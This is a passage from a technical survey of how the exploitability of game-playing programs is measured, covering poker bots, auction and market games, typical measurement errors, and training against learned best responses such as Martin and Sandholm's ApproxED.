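All four competition programs were more than four times as exploitable as a program that always folds, which loses 750. Restricting the bet sizes can make a test misleading, as it did for the fifth program. When bets are limited to that program's own sizes, an exact best response wins 90 from it, but local best response loses 536 to it. With 56 sizes, local best response wins 2,403, because the program handles unfamiliar bets badly. The 2026 poker network that beat local best response by about 1.6 big blinds per hand faced only the smaller set of bet sizes, so that result does not rule out large losses to other bets.

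Neither local best response nor a trained opponent is always the stronger test. Timbers and colleagues compared both with exact values in another version of hold'em, summing the results for the two roles. Against a strategy that always calls, local best response won 2.31 of a possible 2.33 big blinds and the trained opponent won 1.61. Against random play, local best response won 5.69 of a possible 8.80 and the trained opponent won 8.71. Both methods give lower bounds, so the larger figure is the better estimate.

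### Matches against other programs

Match results are a poor measure of exploitability, because an ordinary opponent does not look for a program's weaknesses. Slumbot beat Act1 in the 2016 competition, yet local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues trained a network with a standard reinforcement learning method. The network lost 0.72 chips per hand to a strategy close to equilibrium, but a best response would have won an average of 2.39 from it, slightly more than a best response would win from random play.

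Rankings can also be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that testing against fixed opponents can reward agents that exploit those opponents' weaknesses but are easy to exploit themselves.

Exploitability can also miss differences in playing strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Match results distinguish the two, and so does the amount of training an opponent needs to beat each one.

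### Games with a known equilibrium

A program can be compared directly with the equilibrium in some games, such as Hexner's game, Glicksberg and Gross's game and the example game. Wang and colleagues use a market game in which two firms choose how much to produce in each of up to 30 markets. At the only equilibrium, each firm produces 3 units in each market. They track the distance to this equilibrium during training, because searching for best responses in every round would take too much computation.

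In the market game, distance from equilibrium is a reasonable guide to how much a player can gain by deviating. If both firms produce 3.1 units, each can gain only 0.0225 per market by changing its output. Distance can be misleading when payoffs are steep. In the "rotational game" of *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, each player picks two numbers between −1 and 1, and all of them are zero at equilibrium. The main term of the payoff multiplies one player's numbers by the other's and by 20. If the first player picks (0.01, 0) instead of (0, 0), the opponent can win about 0.20, compared with 0.01 for the same error in the game $xy$. Trained strategies in the rotational game stayed quite exploitable even when they were very close to equilibrium.

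A strategy can also be far from the known equilibrium and still be optimal, like the symmetric mixtures in the game $xy$. A known equilibrium is therefore most useful for checking the evaluator, which should return zero exploitability for the equilibrium and the correct positive value for a deliberately altered strategy.

### Common measurement errors

The most serious error is to measure exploitability on the solver's own grid. Any exact solution of the grid game then has a measured exploitability of zero, including the six-point solutions of the example game, which have a true exploitability of 0.08. Adding actions that the solver did not have reveals the problem. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) avoids this error by assigning probability zero to the omitted actions and computing the players' gains in the full game. Its bounds also include the remaining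 error in solving the small game.

A coarse grid can reverse a conclusion. In one of Naboulsi's auctions with five bid levels, a second private signal lowered a bidder's equilibrium profit by 0.12. With 9 and 17 levels, it raised the profit by 0.07 to 0.10. The five-level solution's error was tiny when measured on its own grid, so that measurement did not reveal the problem.

Another error is to report the final strategy when only the average has a guarantee. The typical sign is exploitability that keeps rising and falling. In a small auction where Naboulsi could compute exact values, the last strategy of a PPO run had an exploitability of 0.052, while the average strategy had 0.021. Averaging the network's weights gave 0.026, so it was a good substitute there, but averaging weights does not generally produce the average strategy.

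Too few samples can make an estimate too high or too low. Suppose the $y$-player uses the exact equilibrium strategy of the example game, and an evaluator computes the $x$-player's best reply to 100 random draws from it. The reply appears to gain 0.021 on average when scored on the same draws, because it is fitted to their chance imbalance, but it loses 0.021 against the true mixture. With 10,000 draws, both figures shrink to 0.0002. Wang and colleagues therefore search for a reply using 100 opponent samples and re-evaluate it on 1,000. If the 1,000 samples are new, this removes the upward error, and the remaining error makes the estimate too low.

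Comparisons between methods are misleading when the stopping rules differ. If error shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, stopping one method at an error of 0.02 and another at 0.01 makes the first look four times as fast. The same happens when two studies use the same threshold but one adds the two players' gains from deviating and the other, like Rudolph and colleagues, reports half the sum.

Methods given the same number of games or gradient updates can also use different amounts of computation. Naboulsi's PPO beat neural fictitious self-play after the same number of games, but took about 300 seconds instead of 187. CFR reached a lower exploitability than either in 69 seconds. Wang and colleagues gave every method 40,000 gradient updates, but drawing an action from a diffusion model takes many network evaluations.

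Unequal tuning is harder to see in published results. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for every method on every game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds, because the best of 50 noisy results is partly due to luck. With equal tuning, neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR did not outperform standard policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which earlier papers had often reported as weak baselines. The test covered five games, four of them similar, and only one algorithm from each of the three families.

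### Training against learned best responses

A program that can estimate exploitability can also try to minimize it directly. In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) improve each player's strategy against a worst-case opponent and prove that exploitability goes to zero. But their method needs a new best response in every iteration, which usually takes too much computation when actions are continuous.

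Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, learn the best responses at the same time as the strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, with strategies $x$ and $y$ and candidate replies $\hat x$ and $\hat y$, the estimated exploitability is

$$u(\hat x,y)-u(x,\hat y).$$

The method adjusts the strategies to lower the measured distance from equilibrium and the replies to raise it. With a single reply per player, training can cycle, because the reply has to be relearned whenever the opponent's strategy shifts enough to change the best reply. One version of the method therefore trains a neural network that takes the current strategies as input and outputs the replies, so the replies can differ from one strategy to another. The other version keeps ten candidate replies per player and updates each strategy against the best of them. It trains every candidate, with more weight on the better ones,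 because if it trained only the best one, the others might never improve.

In the example game, suppose the $y$-player's candidates include −1 and 1. The stronger reply is −1 when $x$ is above 0.2, which pushes $x$ down, and 1 when $x$ is below 0.2, which pushes $x$ up. The $x$-player therefore settles near the equilibrium action.

Martin and Sandholm compared both versions with about ten gradient-based methods. Their versions converged fastest on $xy$, Glicksberg and Gross's game, and Kuhn poker with two and three players. On a three-player version of the coin-matching game, their versions converged while the others diverged. The comparison did not include double oracle or fictitious play, so it shows an advantage only over other gradient-based methods.

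The main risk is that the learned replies are inaccurate, because the strategies then train against replies that miss their weaknesses. If all the $y$-player's candidates in the example game start near 1, play can settle at the local equilibrium $(0.75,1)$ with an estimated exploitability of zero instead of the true 5.5. The exploitability that the method minimizes is therefore not a safe final measure, and an evaluator should repeat the test with a search not used in training.
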